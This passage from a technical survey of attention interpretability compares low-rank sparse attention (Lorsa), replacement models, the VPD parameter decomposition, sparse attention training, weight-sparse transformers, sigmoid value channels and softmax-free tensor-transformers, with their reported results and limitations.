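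The paper's main text puts the share of units that span several heads at about 25%, but its appendix gives a larger share. The appendix measures how many of the original heads are needed to account for 90% of a unit's output. About half of the units need only one head, about a quarter need two, and the rest need three or more, so about half span several heads by this measure. The 90% threshold is strict, though, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head would count as spanning several.

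### Are the new patterns needed?

An experiment on Lorsa's QK circuits gives some idea of how much it gains from learning its own patterns. The measure is the share of the layer's output variance that the replacement fails to explain:

| QK parameters in Lorsa | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Start at random, then trained | 11.3% |
| Start as copies of the original, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copies of the original, kept fixed | 12.4% |

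Lorsa explains about 88% of the variance with the original QK circuits and about 89% with new ones. The team takes this small gap as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original circuits don't contain. Most of Lorsa's accuracy doesn't depend on the new circuits, but they may still matter for interpretation, by gathering into one unit a behaviour that several heads share.

Lorsa also has higher error than an SAE of the same layer. This is expected, because the SAE receives the output it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to compute it from the layer's input. The two tend to make large errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so both may miss the same things, such as very rare features or information that doesn't break up into a few active directions.

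Most Lorsa units are never active, which wastes much of the computation. The team's early attempts to find Q- or K-composition between units in different layers also failed. They had more success with a small two-layer model in which they replaced the attention layers with Lorsa and the MLP layers with transcoders. They traced a complete induction circuit in this model, but it was too weak to show anything more interesting.

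### Replacing the whole model

The OpenMOSS team later combined Lorsa with transcoders in a much larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. They call the result a complete replacement model because learned units replace both the attention and MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can generate its graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model features.

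In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, attention appears only in the edges between features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* adds attention nodes alongside the transcoder nodes. Selecting an attention node shows which tokens its unit reads from, and which single features and pairs of query and key features contribute most to its attention score. The graph can therefore show both the step that copies an answer and why a unit attended to that answer.

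The graphs can still be large. Neuronpedia's listed settings for one layer give it about 16,000 attention units, with 64 active at each token. If all 28 layers have the same settings, about 1,800 attention units are active at each token, not counting transcoder features.

The announcement gives no reconstruction error for these models. The unexplained 11% in the earlier experiment can't stand in for it, because Lorsa's error depends on the model and layer. A single figure for each layer wouldn't be enough anyway. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two measures:

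- Reconstruction is how closely a learned layer's output matches the original layer's output.
- Replacement is how closely the predictions match when the learned layers run together as a whole model.

The second measure matters more here, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Even with only the MLP layers replaced, Ameisen and colleagues' model often predicted a different next token than the original. When Kamath and colleagues tried to replace attention layers too, accumulated errors dominated their graphs. Without a replacement score, it is hard to know how far to trust a graph of Qwen3-1.7B that looks complete.

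The feature pairs in these graphs also explain the attention of the Lorsa units, which have their own QK circuits. They explain a Qwen head's attention only if the head and the Lorsa units attend for the same reasons.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a learned layer can imitate a model's outputs without using the same mechanism. An SAE only has to describe the model's activations, and even awkward features can do that. A transcoder is meant to describe a computation, but different computations can give the same results, just as different algorithms can sort the same list.

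His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs finds this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this input and writes all three outputs at once, although the original layer treats it like any other. The cause is the penalty on active features, since one memorised feature is cheaper than three general ones.

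The output on the repeated input is right, but a small change to the input exposes the difference. Suppose the extra feature is active by the sum of the first three coordinates minus 2, and no other feature is active:

| Input | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Someone who used this transcoder to predict an intervention would wrongly conclude that the first coordinate affects all three outputs.

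Olah proposes fixing this by comparing the layers' Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature almost completely. The penalty is practical to compute because training can compare the effects of random small changes instead of computing both tables in full. But a transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian using features with large weights that are barely active. Olah also doesn't want a perfect match in real models, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that aren't part of the mechanism. He asks readers to treat all of this with low confidence.

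For attention, the risk depends on where the attention pattern comes from. Attention-output SAEs avoid most of it because they don't model the computation. Multi-token transcoders keep the model's patterns, but they can still be wrong about what is read and written, or about how heads are mixed. Lorsa has the most freedom to differ from the model's computation, because it is trained only to match outputs.

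This could matter for heads like the three in the causal scrubbing tests that read earlier copies of the current token. A Lorsa unit that read only the current token could produce the same output with a very different attention pattern. Changing only the value vector at an earlier copy would distinguish the two, because it would affect the original heads but not the Lorsa unit. Ordinary training doesn't favor either pattern.

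### Many units for one behaviour

A faithful replacement can still be a poor explanation if it uses too many units. Luger and colleagues point out that attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a one-dimensional output. This can separate unrelated behaviours in a polysemantic head, but it also splits copying and succession across many units. In Pythia-160M, for example, Lorsa has induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text, in addition to its unit for "you".

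Olah treats this as a question of simplicity rather than faithfulness. Hundreds of accurate rules for copying particular words are harder to understand than one general rule, but they can still faithfully describe what the model does.

Pieces of a larger behaviour can perhaps be regrouped afterwards. In multi-token transcoders, features with similar head loadings are natural candidates for grouping. Grouping Lorsa units by their shared QK circuit is less reliable, because some units that share one have no clear connection in meaning.

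Luger and colleagues suggest trying these methods first on a few early-layer heads that people already understand. They expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three features, one for each behaviour, and to keep the answer-selection head as a single high-rank feature. No method limited to one-dimensional outputs can keep the answer-selection head as a single feature of this kind.

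## Can the parameters be split, or trained, into readable parts?

A replacement layer can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. To avoid this risk, some researchers split an existing model's parameter matrices into simpler parts that add up to the originals, or train a model whose parameters or activations people can read more directly.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

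Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led from the interpretability company Goodfire, split existing matrices with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_c^T + Δ

Each term u_c v_c^T is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. The remainder Δ is what the subcomponents miss, and training keeps it small. Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, subcomponents need not be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions, so they can describe computations in superposition.

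Many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, VPD assumes that the model needs only a few at any one token. A separate network takes the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g, from 0 (not needed at this token) to 1 (fully needed). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1, and the model's predictions should stay the same whichever value it takes. One penalty keeps the total importance low. Another discourages subcomponents that matter very often, because a single rank-one matrix can otherwise hold two unrelated computations.

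Removing any combination of the unneeded parts, not just all of them together, must preserve the model's output. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unneeded. Removing just one shifts the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. The rule also excludes a decomposition that works as a lookup table, with one invented part for each training text, because the parts for other texts could be switched on at the same time and ruin the output.

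Nobody can test every combination of values of r, so VPD's predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), picks them at random. SPD had replaced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which was harder to scale. Researchers used SPD to find induction heads in a toy model and to split one layer of GPT-2 small. But random choices rarely include the worst combination, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained this way could predict worse than random under values of r chosen to cause harm. VPD therefore searches for harmful values during training and trains against the ones it finds.

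### How well the parts reproduce the model

The team applied VPD to a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. Its 24 matrices split into about 10,000 subcomponents that are ever important, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. The loss depends on what happens to the others:

| What remains in the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original matrices | 2.71 |
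| All subcomponents, without the remainders | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 |

The difference between 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

The results are much worse when the values of r are chosen to do the most harm. After 20 steps of searching for such values, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal.

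Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. Every inactive part adds a little noise to the output. The noise normally averages out, but a search could prevent that by keeping all the parts that push in one direction and removing those that push in the other. To stop the search from tailoring its choices to a single text, they make it use the same values of r for every text in a batch. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

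A small circuit found by removing everything else in one fixed way can look far more complete than it is. For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six subcomponents are enough for this prediction when the rest are removed this way, and they raise the probability to 0.895. But the worst choice of values for the remaining subcomponents lowers it to under 0.0005, because the six promote "her" but don't include the parts that keep other predictions down. The stricter test, which prunes against the worst case, leaves 150 subcomponents, and even these only keep the probability at 0.443.

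VPD avoids one problem of learned dictionaries. When the team increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders with larger dictionaries kept splitting their features. But VPD requires a large network to predict causal importance. By the sizes the team lists, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

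### Attention in pairs of subcomponents

Splitting W_Q and W_K also splits the QK circuit. If query subcomponent c reads v_c and writes u_c, and key subcomponent n reads w_n and writes t_n, the attention score at distance d is

s_ij = Σ_c Σ_n (v_c · x_i)(w_n · x_j) · u_c^T R_d t_n

where R_d is the rotation from rotary encoding, and the small remainders are left out. In the model's second attention layer, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents are in use, which gives only 720 pairs. All six heads share the reading directions, but each head has its own slice of u_c and t_n, so the same pair can act strongly in one head and weakly in another.

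Bushnaq and colleagues measure the interaction in two ways. The static measure is the last factor, u_c^T R_d t_n, adjusted for the lengths of the reading directions and the usual signs of the activations. Apart from those signs, it depends only on the parameters. The data-dependent measure is the whole term, including how strongly the current text activates both subcomponents. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3, and the last factor is 0.5 at distance 1 and −0.1 at distance 20, the pair adds 3 to the previous token's score and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the token 20 positions back.

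The pair that directs several heads to recent tokens depends on this rotation. Both of its subcomponents are important at more than 96% of tokens, so without the rotation the pair would add about the same amount to every key's attention score, and the softmax would cancel most of it.

The directions that these heads' OV circuits read overlap about as much as random directions would, or slightly less. This suggests that the heads share a rule for where to attend but carry different information from there, though the team calls the evidence weak. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Their interaction is strongest at longer distances, and different heads use it to find sentence boundaries at different ranges.

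One query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key subcomponent for "it" and another mainly for "there", which lets the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". Most of this happens in one head, with a small part in another, so not every behaviour is spread across many heads.

The detector is crude. A linking verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" several clauses earlier, a mistake one would expect from a rule that matches words without checking that they belong to the same phrase.

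### What VPD does about softmax

In VPD, the terms for pairs of subcomponents add up to attention scores, not attention weights. The same is true of QK attribution, although VPD's pairs come from the model's parameters instead of a dictionary of activations.

The removal tests capture more because they run the whole model. When VPD scales down a subcomponent, the model recomputes its attention patterns, including every softmax denominator, and then runs the later layers. Causal importance should therefore reflect both competition between keys and self-repair. In the example with linking verbs, the query subcomponent responds strongly to "is" in both "it is" and "she is", but it is usually important only in "it is", because "she is" has no matching key.

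Causal importance doesn't show which competitor made the difference, though. Bushnaq and colleagues trace one subcomponent's influence on another using gradients, which understate the effect of removing a part when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. They also say that their graphs describe influence but can't compute the output on their own.

Grouping the rank-one parts into larger mechanisms is another open problem. The team's clustering method groups subcomponents that matter at the same token. The query and key sides of an induction head act at different tokens, so the method could easily fail to group them.

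### Training attention to use fewer connections

Instead of splitting a complicated model, one can train it to become simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give every connection between a query and a key a gate that is either open or closed. The head's output becomes

h_i = Σ_j G_ij A_ij W_OV x_j

where G_ij is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−q_i · k_j)) and 0 otherwise. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as far as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen target.

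Whether a gate opens depends only on its own query and key, and a score of zero gives it an even chance of opening for every query. A head can also do nothing by closing all its gates, without a sink. But the softmax still runs over every visible token before the gates apply, so one still can't work out the size of an open connection from its own pair of tokens. In the earlier example, closing the gate on "Montreal" would remove what "Montreal" writes but leave "Vancouver" with a weight of 0.26 instead of restoring it to 0.83.

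Draye and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2 small and used a cheaper method of fine-tuning for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Original model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, GPT-2 small | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| Loss, OLMo-7B | 2.25 | about 2.29 |
| Connections in use, GPT-2 small | 100% | 0.22% |
| Connections in use, OLMo-7B | 100% | 0.44% |
| Heads needed for 90% of the effect when GPT-2 copies a letter sequence | 61 | 9 |

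A GPT-2 head reading a 64-token text has 2,080 possible connections, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five, far fewer than one for each of the 64 queries. OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks.

Across several tasks, circuits that explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler, because the training had already closed more than 99% of the connections.

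Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. In GPT-2, it took 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a typical edge between features, and analysing a graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

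Draye and colleagues say that their account of these five heads agrees with the earlier work by Kamath and colleagues on opposites. However, Kamath and colleagues found the "opposite" features on the query side in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while in these five heads they mainly affect the keys. The account also describes the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently even though both models give similar predictions.

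### Training with mostly zero parameters

Removing connections between tokens does not make the weight matrices any sparser. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which almost all parameters are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point where they measured them.

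They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. At the same task loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same general performance.

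The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, each a single nonzero parameter:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later head uses the first neuron as its key. Its query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, and the sign of that value determines which mark closes the string.

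On this task, someone can read both the QK and the OV circuit from a few numbers. The neurons and channels involved have 41 connections, of which the task uses nine. The other 32 do something else or nothing on these examples. The team found that some, but not all, of these neurons and channels have the same meaning across the whole training set.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using two effects of softmax. One head has queries close to zero, so it attends evenly and writes the average of an "open bracket" signal. A later head uses this average as its query and has a strong attention sink. Its attention moves off the sink only when the average is high enough, which turns a gradual count into a yes-or-no decision.

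This account predicts that a long nested list can look less nested to the model than a short flat one. If each open bracket contributes 1, two open brackets in a text of 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one open bracket in a text of 10 tokens gives 0.1. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model fails on longer lists, and found that ordinary models of similar ability fail in the same way. This is a strong result for reading parameters, because they used the circuit to predict an error that they then found in other models.

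The two circuits are among the easiest cases, because the team chose them for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. The team's pruning fixes the rest of the model at average values instead of searching for the worst ones. The team also shows that removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task. This is a useful further check, but it doesn't rule out the kind of incompleteness that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their six-part circuit.

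*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero parameters in weight-sparse transformers have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70m.

The main drawback is inefficiency. Gao and colleagues say these sparse models take far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. With a fixed number of nonzero parameters, wider models are more capable and easier to interpret, but the team has not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They have also begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations, and describe the results as preliminary.

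### Naming the value channels

A much smaller change makes only the values easier to read. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each coordinate of the value vector through a sigmoid, so that it lies between 0 and 1:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij σ(W_V x_j)

With a sigmoid applied to the value vector, each coordinate can act as a detector that is on or off for a given token. In an ordinary head, a single value coordinate has no fixed meaning, because W_V and W_O can be changed together to mix the coordinates without changing the head's output. The sigmoid removes most of this freedom. But the product W_OV no longer describes the head, because the sigmoid adds a nonlinear step between W_V and W_O.

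During training, one penalty pushes each detector to stay off most of the time, and another pushes it to be clearly on or off. The first penalty wouldn't work on ordinary values, because training could shrink them all and enlarge W_O to compensate. A second design combines two detectors, a and b, into "a and b", computed as ab, and "a but not b", computed as a(1 − b). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, these are 0.18 and 0.72.

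In models with 125 million parameters, between 38% and 62% of the channels, depending on the design and penalties, varied with the text and were clearly on or off at most tokens. A channel can pass that test without having a recognisable meaning. About half of the channels that Oskin tried to name had a clear meaning, including one for abstract concepts and one for people. If that sample is typical, roughly 20–30% of all channels have a clear meaning.

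Some versions scored worse than an ordinary model, although Oskin describes the performance as equal. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 25.4% and a perplexity of 109. The version with a sigmoid in every head and both penalties had an accuracy of 23.1% and a perplexity of 146. A version that used the two-detector design in half the heads did better than the ordinary model, with 27.3% and 94. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

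### Which half of attention is harder to read?

Oskin changes the values because he considers the QK circuit already legible. He argues that anyone can plot an attention pattern and see where a head reads, while the vector the head moves has no obvious meaning. Researchers at Anthropic see the QK circuit as the main difficulty. When they freeze the patterns, they can trace much of what heads move, but how the patterns form remains largely unexplained.

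The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by reading a circuit. A plotted attention pattern shows the QK circuit's result on one text, but not why the circuit produced it. For example, the plots in HeadVis were not enough to explain why a head attended from "Ivory" to the word "a".

Oskin's evidence that values are opaque depends on the method used to read them. In his ordinary model, translating attention head outputs directly into vocabulary tokens gave incoherent lists. But sparse autoencoders find many interpretable features in attention outputs, and Oskin attributes the failure to the vocabulary rather than to attention. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view that the formation of the attention pattern is the less understood half of attention. Oskin's design leaves queries, keys and softmax unchanged, so even naming every value channel would not explain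 how the pattern forms.

### Removing softmax

The most direct response to that problem is to remove the softmax, as in the simplest form of linear attention:

h_i = Σ_j (x_i^T W_QK x_j) W_OV x_j

In a one-layer model without layer normalisation or softmax, skip-trigrams can be read directly from the parameters, because the effect of a source token on a possible next token is exactly its QK entry times its OV entry. Bugs such as "keep … in bay" remain, since softmax doesn't cause them.

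Scores can be negative, so the signs need more care than before. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal, reads rules such as "lake … new" followed by "or" from the parameters of a toy model. In some of these rules, the QK and OV entries are both negative and multiply to give a positive effect. Looking only for large positive attention scores would miss these rules.

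MLP layers need a similar change. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* studies layers that multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying an activation function. Each output is then exactly a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, with coefficients that come from the parameters. Models that use such layers for both attention and MLPs are called tensor-transformers.

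The description is exact, but its expansion still grows exponentially with depth, as it does for ordinary attention. The head above multiplies three residual stream vectors together, one from the query position and two from the key position. A second such layer multiplies three of those results, so it can involve products of nine of the original vectors, and a third layer can involve products of 27. Unlike the expansion for ordinary attention, this one doesn't contain attention patterns that someone has to compute separately for each text.

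Performance may suffer only modestly. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that a model with 500 million parameters needed about 4% more training data than a standard one to reach the same loss. It estimates the difference at anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. This comparison treats the two models as equally fast per training step, but softmax attention ran much faster in practice because its code was optimised.

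Removing softmax also isn't enough if another part of the model adds back a similar nonlinear step. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a text classifier without softmax in which the contributions of the words add up exactly to the final score. Replacing its bilinear layer with one that uses GELU, a common activation function, hardly changed accuracy, but the contributions no longer added up. The gap between their sum and the score was typically 0.004 but reached 6. Putting softmax back lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the researchers don't count this against softmax, because that version trained poorly without layer normalisation and they had not tuned its settings.
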